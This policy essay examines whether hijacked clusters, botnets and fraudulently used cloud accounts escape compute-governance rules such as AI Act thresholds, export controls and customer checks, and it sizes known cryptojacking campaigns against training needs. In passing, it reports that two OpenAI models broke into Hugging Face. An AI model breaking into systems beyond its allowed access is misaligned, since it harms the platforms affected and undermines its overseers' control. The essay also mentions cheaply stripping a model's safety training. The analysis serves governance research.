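# Hijacked and Botnet Computing Power as a Loophole in Compute Governance

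## What compute governance controls and how stolen computing power might escape it

Compute governance is the attempt to oversee advanced AI through the specialised chips that supply its computing power ("compute"), the data centres that house them and the cloud companies that rent them out. A government might restrict chip exports, make companies report very large training projects, or require cloud companies to identify their customers (know-your-customer rules, or KYC). All of these measures rely on someone openly owning, selling or renting the hardware.

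For years, criminals have mined cryptocurrency by taking over machines they neither own nor rent, a practice known as cryptojacking. Some of those machines contain AI chips. Could a sanctioned state, a criminal group or anyone else governments want to keep away from advanced AI use hijacked machines to build or run it?

### Why chips are a handle

Building an AI system takes data, algorithms and compute. Anyone who obtains a copy of the data or algorithms can make another, but a chip is a physical object, and capacity that one person is using is unavailable to anyone else. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) base their case for governing compute on this difference. They list four properties that make such governance practical: large amounts of compute are detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and very few firms make the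 chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, uses the first three as the rationale. Theft affects each property differently.

Large AI computing clusters are hard to hide because of their size and power use. Sastry and colleagues calculate that 20,000 Nvidia H100s, the data-centre chip that serves as the field's standard unit, draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that by 2025 the largest training runs needed well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households. It is harder to tell what a cluster is being used for, though measuring its power use may help. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated facilities whose operators had declared that they were not training models. Their method caught at least 96% of undisguised training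 runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute readings, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way. In small-scale training, the disguise required 93% to 267% more compute for the same result.

That work treats the operator as the suspect. When someone hijacks a cluster, the operator is the victim and has good reason to help detect the hijacking. But a meter shows only that training is under way, not who it is for, so a thief's run would stand out much less on a cluster that already trains models all day.

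Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can cut off its users. Sastry and colleagues write that hackers can in theory exploit someone's compute, but "they can easily be expelled once their intrusion is detected." This seems right, but it depends entirely on detection. Owners may notice an intrusion because their own work slows down, but they get no such warning when the chips are otherwise idle. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) notes that commercial GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip that does most AI work) have no trustworthy built-in monitoring of their use, so someone could repurpose them undetected.

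Counting chips is easy by comparison, because so few companies make them. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPU design, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC in turn depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates the world's supply by following just five designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. But a hijacking doesn't change any of these counts, because the chip stays in its rack and the sales record still shows a legitimate buyer.

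### What the chips do, and how to measure it

Training produces a model. Chips process an enormous amount of text or other data and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve its predictions. Training a large model takes thousands of chips working together for weeks or months.

Fine-tuning trains an existing model a little further, on a smaller set of examples, to change its manner or add a skill. It usually needs a tiny fraction of the compute used in the original training. Sastry and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used one GPU and $200 to remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, whose parameters were public.

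Inference is running the finished model to answer questions. A single answer takes far less compute than a training run, but serving millions of users takes a great deal, and most of the world's AI compute goes to inference.

The unit for all three is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. The total for any job follows from four quantities:

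**total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time**

Peak speed is what the manufacturer's data sheet promises, in FLOP per second. Utilisation is the share of that speed that a real workload achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, and 40% is a fair figure for well-run training. An H100 has a peak of 990 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision (the number of binary digits with which it stores each value). One H100 running for one day, or 86,400 seconds, therefore does

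1 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP.

This figure can be used to convert the compute for any training run into a number of chips and days. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or some 585,000 H100-days. That is equivalent to running 6,500 chips for three months or 1,600 for a year. Sastry and colleagues estimate that renting the hardware for a run of that size would have cost roughly $100 million at the prices of the time, assuming 30% utilisation. AlphaFold 2, a specialised model that predicts the shapes of proteins, needed less than 10^23 FLOP, which a hundred H100s could perform in a month.

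Developing a model also takes more computing power than the final training run uses. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* counts research separately from training and inference, since developers run many experiments before they commit to a design. A thief who copied a published recipe could skip much of this research, but one who wanted to overtake the leading companies would still need to do most of it.

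Chips differ in speed, so it helps to convert them to H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the amount of hardware that matches the computing speed of one H100, about 10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. Some published figures, including those of You and colleagues, use 8-bit precision instead, which matters for older chips. Google's TPU v3 peaks at 123 trillion operations per second at either precision, while the H100 is twice as fast at 8-bit as at 16-bit. A TPU v3 therefore equals about 0.12 of an H100 at 16-bit precision and 0.06 at 8-bit.

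Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that the AI chips sold worldwide had passed 15 million H100-equivalents, measured by 8-bit performance. A training run the size of GPT-4's, spread over three months, would occupy about one in 2,300 of them. There is plenty of computing power to steal, but it would be difficult for one thief to control enough of it at the same time.

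### Four kinds of hijacked compute

Hijacked compute is computing power that someone uses without the valid consent of its owner or provider. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, has an entry called *Resource Hijacking* that covers much of this, from cryptocurrency mining to mass text messages sent at a victim's expense. For AI, four cases need to be considered separately because each gives the thief something different.

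**Intrusion into a cluster.** The attacker breaks into servers run by a company, university or laboratory and uses them for other work. According to MITRE ATT&CK, servers and cloud systems are common targets because of their large capacity. If the victim trains AI models, the attacker may gain many AI chips already linked by fast connections. ShadowRay, a campaign against servers running the AI software Ray, was an intrusion of this kind.

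**A botnet of personal machines.** A botnet is a set of compromised machines under one operator's remote control. *Zero Botnets* (2022) describes them as "usually unconsenting computing systems". Consent distinguishes a volunteer computing project from a botnet. In Folding@home, for example, members of the public lent their computers to simulate proteins. At its peak the project had 280,000 GPUs, and it was the first pool of computers to pass 10^18 FLOP per second, the theoretical speed of about a thousand H100s. Kryś and colleagues warn against applying that speed to AI, which is a very different workload.

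**A cloud account opened or used by fraud** gives the thief machines that the provider believes it is renting to a genuine customer. These too can be AI chips with fast connections between them, since most AI developers rent their compute from cloud companies. The thief may have invented an identity, paid with someone else's money or taken over a real customer's account. The amount of compute stolen depends on how much the provider will supply before it becomes suspicious, whereas an intruder can take only what the victim already had running.

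**Stolen access to a hosted model.** Many companies run their models on their own servers and sell access over the internet. Someone with a customer's stolen credentials can query the model and leave the customer with the bill. This is the usual form of LLMjacking, a term that also covers running language models on servers their owners have left exposed. Since September 2024, MITRE ATT&CK has had a separate entry for hijacked cloud services, whose examples include language-model queries. In August 2026, Business Standard described an attacker who had used a stolen cloud identity to query several models in several regions. The victim was liable to pay for each successful request.

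Intrusions, botnets and fraudulent accounts can all let a thief control a machine and choose what it runs. Stolen access to a hosted model gives the thief only the model's outputs. The provider keeps the parameters and still applies any filters it has, and the thief cannot train a new model there. The thief might use the outputs as training data for another model, but would need other machines to train it.

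The definition excludes some related cases. Burglars who steal chips from a warehouse physically possess them, and the owner can no longer shut them out remotely. Smuggled chips belong to a buyer who paid for them, even though the sale broke an export law. A customer who rents chips under its own name has the provider's consent, even if a government objects to that customer. A front company that pays its bills but lies about who controls it is harder to classify. It counts as hijacking here because the provider consented to serve somebody else, although it involves no hacking and the provider loses no money.

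### The loophole as an argument

The claim that stolen compute is a serious loophole is really several claims at once. Set out in order, they are:

1. The rules do not reach the thief.
2. A thief can steal enough compute.
3. The thief can make it work as one system and hold it for long enough.
4. What it yields is dangerous.
5. No easier route makes the theft pointless.

All five conditions have to hold for the same actor and the same purpose. Showing that botnets are huge and that clusters have fast connections does not establish a loophole if no thief can get both size and fast connections.

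The claim about the rules looks the safest. Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers to report their own compute, whether or not the law sets a threshold such as the EU's 10^25 FLOP, and that none of them has an independent technical means of checking. Someone who steals computing power can't be expected to report it. But the owner of the hijacked machines may be a large cloud company with legal duties and a security team, so the rules may still reach the hardware even if they miss the thief.

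Under the formula, a thief with fewer chips can compensate by running them for longer, but the owner may notice in the extra time. Making the chips work as one system is a separate problem. In ordinary training, chips constantly exchange updates over very fast links, which home computers and scattered servers lack. Low-communication training has made this less of an obstacle by letting separate groups of chips work alone for many steps and compare results only rarely. It often reduces the exchanges, by a factor of as much as 500, and by 2025 start-ups had used it to train models of around 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents. But these methods do not reduce the amount of compute that training needs, as Kryś and colleagues point out, so a thief who uses them still has to find all the chips.

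Whether a model trained on stolen compute is dangerous depends partly on when the thief finishes training it. Sastry and colleagues observe that the compute needed to reach any fixed level of ability falls each year, while the compute needed to match the best models rises. A stolen cluster that would once have produced an alarming model may later produce one no better than those anyone can download. A competent adversary will also compare stealing compute with easier routes, such as smuggling chips, renting them, stealing a finished model, or using an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download and run.

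Whether stolen computing power is a loophole may also depend on whether it is used to train a model or run one. The hard parts of training a large model are getting enough chips and coordinating them. Running one largely avoids both problems. In 2024 a single copy of a leading model needed perhaps a few dozen chips, smaller models need far less, and separate copies do not have to communicate. But it is doubtful that a thief who runs a few copies escapes much control. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing from compute governance, and accept that such governance could not reliably reach these uses anyway. Someone doing the same thing on a lawfully bought machine would face no compute rule either, so the theft saves money and perhaps conceals an identity. Thousands of copies, however, need the kind of data centre that governments can find, so a thief working at that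 scale might have a control to evade.

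## Whether compute thresholds, export controls and customer checks were meant to bind thieves

Compute rules put duties either on whoever develops a model or on whoever owns, sells or rents out the hardware. A contract usually connects the two, so an authority that finds one can find the other. A thief has no contract with the owner, who may not know the training is happening.

### Rules for people who train models

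The best-known threshold in force is in the EU's AI Act. The consolidated text of July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The count covers all computation used for training, with no exception for stolen machines. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it. The provider must also test the model, limit its risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and its hardware against theft and misuse. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

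All of this applies only if there is a provider. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines the provider of a general-purpose model as whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark. Placing it on the market means supplying it in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not for payment. A gang that trains a model and keeps it for its own frauds does not place it on the market. The Commission's guidelines do count some internal use, including use that affects the rights of people in the EU, so a lawyer might argue that defrauding people there qualifies. But the guidelines are not binding, and they seem to have been written for very different cases. Even if the argument succeeded, the penalty would be a fine on a gang that publishes no accounts and whose members already risk prison for the break-in.

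Most fine-tuning falls outside these duties, whoever does it. Under the same guidelines, someone who modifies an existing model becomes a provider only by using more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, puts the training compute of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1-405B at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A third of that is about 370,000 H100-days. A thief with a thousand stolen H100s, or a company that owns a thousand, could fine-tune the model for a year without exceeding that amount.

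American thresholds are higher. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, as Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) notes, covers developers who train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. According to Rahman, they must be open about their safety practices, report incidents and make no false statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million. Because the law applies to training rather than sale, it could in principle cover a thief. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, uses the same 10^26 figure and also requires large developers to report safety incidents. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares state bills up to June 2026 and finds that the most demanding ones failed, while those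 that became law were modest and mirrored what the industry already did. Laws based on the existing practices of large AI companies do little about other actors, such as thieves.

The federal Executive Order 14110, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, from the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, says the rule's basic intention was to "make sure OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, and Meta talk to the federal government". If that is right, the rule's drafters were not thinking about stolen machines.

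### Rules for people who hold the hardware

As Ansari describes it, the same order also required cloud providers, until it lapsed, to report any cluster with networking above 100 gigabits per second and a capacity of more than 10^20 operations per second. That capacity is about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. Such a duty still applies when someone steals computing power, but the government would have learned from the report where the chips were, not whether an intruder was using them.

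Export controls bind the seller. Under rules that the US Commerce Department issued in October 2022 and October 2023, a company needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to China. Ansari observes that these controls assume but cannot ensure that someone can check who uses a chip after the sale, and that a restricted buyer can't get the same computing power through the cloud. Hijacking exploits both gaps. A hacker in Pyongyang who runs a job on a hijacked server in Ohio has moved no chip across a border, and the company that sold the server has done nothing wrong.

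The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to address the cloud gap. The bill would let the Commerce Department control remote access to restricted chips as it controls their shipment. It would matter much more to a cloud company that knowingly rents chips to a restricted customer than to a hacker, whose access is already a crime.

Of the three measures, customer checks came closest to being designed with criminals in mind. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. The identity requirement goes back to an executive order of January 2021, which addressed foreign hackers who rent American servers and attack from them. The drafters therefore had malicious people in mind, but expected them to sign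 up as customers. The check doesn't catch someone who has taken over a genuine customer's account, because the name on file is correct. The Commerce Department had not finalised the rule when the Biden administration left office in January 2025.

Hyperdimensional objects to the reporting half for another reason. A cloud company can't investigate everyone, so such rules tend to apply only above some quantity of compute, and anyone who knows the quantity can divide a run among several providers and stay below it. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required customer checks only when a customer used enough compute to train a covered model. A thief who takes compute from many small victims has already divided the run, so no single owner or provider would have anything large enough to report.

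### A treaty that would follow the chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes far stricter rules. Its draft treaty aims to stop anyone from building an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. States would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, would have to be registered and housed in a declared facility. Inspectors would continuously check what its chips were doing.

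The limit of 16 is there to make illegal training slow. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, at 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation, would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, the second figure becomes five years. On those same slower assumptions, the various thresholds come to:

| Training compute | What it triggers | H100s needed to reach it in three months |
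|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Approval and monitoring under the draft treaty | 3 |
| 10^23 FLOP | EU guideline for a general-purpose model | 32 |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban under the draft treaty | 320 |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU presumption of high-impact capabilities | 3,200 |
| 10^26 FLOP | SB 53, the RAISE Act and the revoked US order | 32,000 |

Inspectors who check workloads don't need to know whose they are. If an intruder took over a declared cluster and began a forbidden run, the inspectors should notice it just as they would if the owner were cheating. Of the arrangements here, only this one would cover thieves by design, although Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for it does not yet exist.

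Botnets are a harder case, because the draft treaty would forbid one with more than 16 H100-equivalents without providing much of a way to find it. The draft counts chips as one cluster if they are "networked to perform workloads together", so such a botnet would be illegal wherever its machines were, but nobody would declare it. For smaller sets of chips, the draft asks states to make "reasonable efforts" to watch for people buying and aggregating them, but a botnet operator buys no chips and leaves every machine where it is. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that the search may become quite difficult below 100 chips.

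### A hacked university

Suppose that a group under sanctions breaks into a European university's cluster of 400 H100s and trains a language model on it for three months. Hyperdimensional credits most universities with a few hundred GPUs at best, shared among the whole faculty, so this is a generous case. It also assumes that the group takes the entire cluster without the other users complaining. The run would come to

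400 × 91 days × (3.4 × 10^19) ≈ 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

The group would need two years to reach about an eighth of the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. That amount would exceed the limit in the draft treaty's ban.

The group has committed a computer crime but has so far done nothing notable under the AI Act. Its model took more than 10^23 FLOP to train, which the Commission uses as a guide to what counts as general-purpose. If the group supplied the model commercially in Europe, it would therefore have to give the Commission technical documentation on request and publish a summary of the training data, though it seems unlikely to do either.

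The university did not develop the model or place it on the market, so it is not the provider. It is not a "deployer" either, because a deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. The Act's serious incident reports cover harm caused by AI systems, and here the intruders were only making one. Other laws may apply. If the intruders reached personal data and put people at risk, the EU's data protection regulation would give the university 72 hours to tell the data protection authority, but that report would be about the data. Sanctions law generally forbids making resources available to a listed group. A victim who knows nothing about the group has hardly done that, though a university that discovered the intrusion and let it continue would be in a weaker position.

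If the university rents its cluster from an American cloud company, the company has checked the identity of a genuine customer. If the January 2024 proposal had become law and the company had noticed a large training run that met the proposal's test, it would have reported the university, which held the account but wasn't doing the training. The chip exporter is even further removed from the hijacking. It sold the chips to the buyer it named, and they are still in the building where it sent them.

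So only the thief has clearly breached a compute rule, and nobody has to report anything to an AI regulator. This would change slightly if the victim were a company that provides a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in the EU. Such a company must protect the hardware behind the model, so a break-in might reveal a breach of that duty. It is less certain that the company would have to report the break-in. Anthropic (2026), in a policy framework published in June, proposes that large developers report critical safety incidents to a government agency within 15 days. Its list of incidents includes stolen or maliciously altered model weights (the parameters), but not somebody else's training run on the company's chips.

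Reports can be slow even when everyone involved is well known. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

Under the draft treaty, the university's government would have to halt and report any run it discovered above the thresholds. Failing to discover one would also put it in a difficult position, because the treaty obliges states to prevent such runs on their territory and presumes that any unauthorised run above the limits is an attempt at superintelligence. Other governments would then see a forbidden model come out of a national university and hear that hackers were responsible, and some would not believe it. A government that wanted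 to cheat could also blame hackers for its own run, so the possibility of hijacking would weaken the treaty somewhat even if no hijacking ever happened.

### What the thresholds are for

One response to the university case is that compute governance has not failed, because thresholds exist to make a few visible companies test their models and disclose the risks, and breaking into computers is a matter for the police. Similarly, car thieves who drive without a licence do not show that the licensing law is defective. A 2025 essay by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind supports this view of thresholds. It suggests that the aim of counting compute could be to pick out the models that deserve scrutiny, with other tests used to assess what those models can do.

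Anthropic's framework fits this reading well. It recommends a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's, but the rules would apply only to developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A hijacker is unlikely to meet either financial condition. The threshold is lower because leading companies now need less compute. Kaplan (2026) discloses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took under 10^26 FLOP.

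On the other reading, a threshold is a barrier meant to stop dangerous models. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) examines what could cause governments to lose the ability to restrain AI development if they later decided to. He argues that training thresholds work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters to train and any model that can be trained below the threshold remains harmless.

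Theft bears mostly on the word "monitored" in the first condition. A hijacked data centre is large, but at present only its owners are sure to be monitoring it, and they do so for their own reasons. A botnet avoids large clusters altogether, if it can train a model at all. A developer could also get round this condition without theft, by buying enough hardware and spreading it over sites too small for Scher and colleagues' register. Rahman estimates that this would cost $1.6 million for 10^24 FLOP, $31 million for 10^25 and $3.8 billion for 10^26. A thief avoids that expense and leaves no record of a purchase.

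The second condition can fail even if nobody steals computing power. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At those rates, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today would take 10^24 in seven months to two years. Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, adds to the problem. The Epoch AI essay points out that compute rules typically count only the small model's training, although much of what it learns comes from the large one. Once a dangerous model can be trained on hardware that anyone may own, many people besides thieves could train it.

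Which reading is right depends on the rule. Barnett himself says that close monitoring of training matters less to a system built on legal liability or companies' own reports, and the AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act fit that description fairly well. These laws do not reach thieves, but this gap does little to weaken them because they were never meant to keep anyone from having a model. The same gap would greatly weaken a ban like the one Scher and colleagues propose.

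Among the rules now in force, theft is most plausibly a loophole in export controls. The United States restricts chip exports so that particular countries will have less computing power for AI. If one of those countries hijacks the chips, it temporarily gets the computing power the controls were meant to withhold, even if the exporter obeyed the law.

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, argues in *It's Just Distributed Computing* (2025) that what people call AI is an outgrowth of networked computing, made of the same devices, networks, software and data as everything else digital. On this view, AI compute can't be governed separately from other computing. Rules aimed at it will either miss most of it or turn into control of computing in general, and governments would do better to regulate particular uses.

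This objection has some force in the case of hijacking, because botnets are made up of ordinary people's computers, and a regime that tried to keep thieves from using them would have to supervise nearly everyone. But the objection is much weaker against rules for large clusters. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few big data centres, as Barnett notes, and Scher and colleagues' limit of 16 H100-equivalents would affect almost no private individuals. A government can regulate the owners of those data centres, including by requiring them to keep intruders out, without claiming authority over every laptop.

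## The largest known hijacked fleets compared with what training needs

The rules now in force mostly miss thieves, so the seriousness of the loophole depends largely on whether a thief can steal enough computing power to matter. Security companies have documented four large campaigns against servers that run AI software, and in 2020 intruders broke into several of Europe's academic supercomputers. Investigators usually count machines, but training depends on how many AI chips those machines contain. That number is harder to find out and sometimes has to be inferred from details such as the rental price.

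Many published figures also count servers that are exposed but not necessarily compromised. An exposed server is one that anyone on the internet can reach without proper protection. Researchers can count these by scanning the internet, but to count compromised servers, which an intruder has taken over, they have to look inside them or watch their traffic. The biggest figures are therefore nearly always counts of exposed servers.

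### Ray clusters

Ray is an open-source program that divides a computing job among many machines. Its developers intend it for closed networks, but many users leave it open to the internet. Intruders exploited this exposure in the first ShadowRay campaign, which MITRE's *ShadowRay* dates from September 2023 to March 2024. They attacked organisations in education, cryptocurrency, biopharmaceuticals and other sectors. The campaign was the first known attack on working AI systems through the software that runs them.

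The size of that campaign is uncertain. Oligo Security, the firm that discovered it, reported thousands of compromised servers in *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*. *ShadowRay 2.0*, by two of the firm's researchers (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), repeats that claim but also puts the number of servers exposed at the time in the thousands. Both statements may be true, but they don't show what share of the exposed servers the intruders had taken.

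SOCRadar, another security company, reports that some of the machines had Nvidia A6000s, workstation cards that were out of stock on Nvidia's website. An A6000 peaks at about 155 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, so it takes six or seven to match one H100. The intruders mined cryptocurrency and stole passwords and data. Researchers traced the first mining program to 21 February 2024, about a month before Oligo made the campaign public.

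In ShadowRay 2.0, which Oligo found in early November 2025, different attackers exploited the same weakness. Lumelsky and Elbaz put the number of exposed Ray servers at more than 230,000 in one place and more than 200,000 in another. Many later accounts wrongly describe all of these as hijacked. According to Lumelsky and Elbaz, researchers had confirmed only "a portion" as vulnerable or already compromised, and some were honeypots, decoys that defenders set up to attract attackers. CyberScoop's *Hackers turn open-source AI framework into global cryptojacking operation* distinguished exposed servers from compromised ones, but nobody has published a figure for the compromised servers alone.

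The best evidence of scale is a single cluster of more than a thousand machines, on which the attackers were running about 60% of the processors at full capacity. Lumelsky and Elbaz estimate that renting a cluster like this would cost over $3 million a year in one part of their report and $4 million in another. They put the price of renting one Nvidia A100, the data-centre chip that preceded the H100, at $3 to $4 an hour, or $26,000 to $35,000 a year. If the cluster's entire price were for A100s, it would have contained about 85 to 150 of them.

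An A100 peaks at 312 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, or 0.315 of an H100. The largest hijacked AI cluster that Oligo described was therefore equivalent to at most about 47 H100s, and probably far fewer, because machines without A100s also accounted for some of its $3 million annual cost. Spread over a thousand machines, that cost comes to 34 cents an hour each, around a tenth of the hourly price of one A100, so most of the machines can't have had one.

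The attackers ran miners on clusters with A100s, and their programs checked for GPUs and used any they found. But they also accepted much less powerful machines. Some of their scripts required only four processor cores, a minimum the attackers later raised to eight. They labelled a machine with eight cores and full administrator rights "VERY GOOD BOY". Many laptops have eight cores, while a cloud server with eight A100s typically has about 96 cores.

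The attackers had little reason to be selective about which machines they hijacked. They mostly mined Monero, a currency that suits ordinary processors, and each machine can earn money without help from the others.

The campaign may have been running since September 2024, fourteen months before Oligo found it. The code-sharing sites GitLab and GitHub removed the attackers' accounts in November 2025, but the attackers opened a new one within two hours of the last removal. These dates show how long the operation lasted, but not how long the attackers held any particular machine. The only precise duration in the report is 22 hours, for a remote connection to a compromised cluster.

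Several gangs had found the same clusters and were shutting down each other's miners, as well as the owners' own work. A thief who wanted to train a model for 100 days would have to keep other thieves out and escape the owner's notice for all that time.

Besides mining, the attackers took database passwords and used some machines to flood other websites with traffic. One server gave access to 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, AI models and datasets, most of what its owner had produced over several years. That archive might have been worth more than the cluster to someone who wanted AI rather than money.

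### Image generators and model gateways

ComfyUI is a popular program for generating images with models such as Stable Diffusion. According to heise's *ComfyUI servers*, attackers began a campaign on 12 March 2026 that targeted copies their owners had left open to the internet. Here too, the figure is for exposed servers. Censys' *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet*, the original report, counts just over 1,000 of them and does not say that the attackers had taken them all.

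These ComfyUI servers are more likely than most to have a GPU, because generating images without one is very slow. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attackers used them to mine Monero and Conflux. People normally mine Conflux on GPUs, which also suggests that the servers had them. But many people run ComfyUI on a single gaming card, and nobody has published a breakdown of the chips in the hijacked machines.

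The PoeLLM malware campaign is the only one of the four server campaigns with a precise count of compromised machines. Kapko (2026), in *PoeLLM malware has assembled a sweeping botnet*, cites a count by Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecoms company Lumen, of more than 3,400 servers taken over between April and October 2026. Most of the servers were in the US and Western Europe, and the operator used them to mine cryptocurrency and look for more victims.

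Most of the victims were running AI software, but they did not necessarily have AI chips. Markovic (2026), in *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers*, names LiteLLM and Ollama as the main targets. LiteLLM is a gateway that passes requests on to models hosted by companies such as OpenAI, so its server needs no AI chip. Ollama runs models on the machine itself, but it can run small ones on an ordinary processor. Hundreds of the other victims were running a PDF converter or a tool for storing code.

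A researcher at Black Lotus Labs told Kapko that the operator had built "a private army of AI-enabled proxies". This is a fair warning about what the operator could do with stolen passwords and access to models, but it is weak evidence of computing power. The operator's known activity is more mundane. The main thing the first 900 victims had in common was contact with a Russian mining service, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say*.

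Other recent intruders had similar aims. Microsoft (2026) described several break-ins to AI infrastructure in August. In one, the intruders sought the passwords the victim used to access hosted models. In another, they installed mining software and then collected data.

### Europe's supercomputers in 2020

In May 2020, several European academic computing centres shut out their users within days of each other after discovering intruders. They included the University of Edinburgh, which ran the British national supercomputer ARCHER, and centres in Munich, Jülich, Dresden and Baden-Württemberg. The Swiss national centre in Lugano also closed external access. The intruders had used stolen login details to move between institutions. ARCHER was offline for more than a week while its operators replaced every user's credentials.

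The security team of EGI, a federation of European research computing centres, described two sets of intrusions, one by a group that mined Monero and another whose purpose it did not know. Most accounts are less careful and describe the intrusions as a cryptocurrency theft. Few of the centres published how long the intruders had been inside their systems or how much computing they had used.

These were among the most powerful computers in Europe, but most of their power was of little use for AI. ARCHER had 118,080 processor cores and no GPUs. Its peak was about 2.6 × 10^15 FLOP per second at the 64-bit precision that scientific simulation needs, and twice that at 32-bit. Its processors got no faster at lower precision, so the whole machine was equal to about five H100s.

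The Swiss centre's Piz Daint, then the fastest supercomputer in Europe, had 5,704 Nvidia P100 GPUs. At 16-bit precision, their combined computing power equals that of about 107 H100s, which would fit in 14 servers. No one has shown that the intruders controlled all of Piz Daint, or even that they ran anything on it.

### What a training run needs now

An H100 at 40% utilisation does 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days. The table gives the number of chips that would have to run for 100 days without interruption to reach each level of training compute. It includes A100s because they are the best chips that Oligo reported the attackers controlled.

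| Training compute | H100s for 100 days | A100s for 100 days | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 29 | 93 | More than AlphaFold 2 needed |
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 930 | Limit in the draft treaty's ban |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 9,300 | About half of GPT-4 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 93,000 | More than most Claude models of 2026 |

Until recently, comparing a stolen fleet with the best models meant relying on outside estimates of the compute used to train them. Epoch AI, for example, estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. On the table's assumptions, that is 146,000 H100s running for 100 days, far more computing power than any hijacking on record has captured.

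Kaplan disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the year's Claude models took under 10^26 FLOP to train. Some of those models were the most capable of their time, so the disclosure lowered the estimate of how much computing power a hijacked fleet would need to train a leading model. The passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) adds that "in many cases they used considerably less." Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and developers reward its successes. A figure for the first stage alone could have left out a large amount of computation.

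A thief would therefore need at most 29,000 H100s for 100 days to match one of these models. If the model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which would fit "considerably less", the number falls to about 8,800. Training such a model takes at least five times less compute than Grok 4 did, and may take more than fifteen times less. Earlier comparisons that showed a hijacker to be hopelessly far from the frontier overstated the gap by about the same factor.

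The strongest models may still need more compute. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of training compute, points out that "most" allows for Anthropic's strongest models to have exceeded 10^26 FLOP. Nesov now guesses that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models on about 25,000 H100s' worth of hardware, half the earlier estimate of 50,000. Nesov also guesses that the model whose training Anthropic has delayed until January 2027 will take 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, or roughly 440,000 H100s for 100 days.

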